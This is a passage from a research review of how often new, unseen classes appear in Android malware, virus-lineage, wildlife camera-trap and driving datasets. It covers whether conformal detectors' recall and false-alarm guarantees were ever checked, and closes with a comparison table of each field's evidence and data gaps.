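In the malware and virus records, new classes keep arriving and their shares can change within weeks. In LAMDA, the mix of families changed every year after the first. In Henan, α changed too quickly for a two-month mixture sample. Neither record gives the share of real deployments in which a guarantee fails, because the researchers did not choose their fields or periods at random.

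Even when an assumption is broken, recall can stay above 95% if new families happen to be easy to detect. None of these malware or virus studies measured whether a threshold with a recall guarantee achieved that recall. Kalný and colleagues ran Transcendent, a detector based on conformal p-values, but they measured only how well its rejections correlated with changes in accuracy. The average correlation was 0.23 for one version and slightly negative for another. They did not report whether false alarms stayed within a limit.

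These records probably understate how many new classes are rare, because classes that appear briefly and vanish are the most likely to be missing. A malware family needs an expert report to enter AndroTruth, a lineage needs a sequenced sample from at least one patient to be recorded, and a camera-trap species needs ten images in an interval to enter StreamTrap's main tests.

| Field | Share of unseen classes | Evidence of bursts | How new classes begin | What the collection leaves out |
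|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, LAMDA | Share of programs unknown; 12.5–48% of the families found each year after 2013 were new | No counts | Yearly totals are too coarse to tell | Programs that only one to three engines flagged; the true ratio of malware to harmless software |
| Android malware, AndroTruth | 23–79% of later malware, depending on the cut-off year | A peak in 2023, largely from one family | Godfather peaked at least two years after its first program | Harmless software; families without a public expert report |
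| Virus lineages | From 0.19% to about 30% for BA.3.2, depending on the country | Simulations show the effect of clustered sampling but don't measure how common it is | Some dominate within seven weeks, some stay rare for months, and some vanish | Infections that nobody tested or sequenced |
| Wildlife | At most 10% of images in the Gabon test, if its errors included all unlisted species | Three to more than ten pictures each time an animal sets off a camera | Thirty-day intervals are too coarse to tell | Species with fewer than ten images in an interval; almost nine in ten cameras |
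| Driving | Unknown if designers select scenes for their rarity | One encounter can produce hundreds of images | Unknown without dated records of ordinary journeys | Most ordinary driving |
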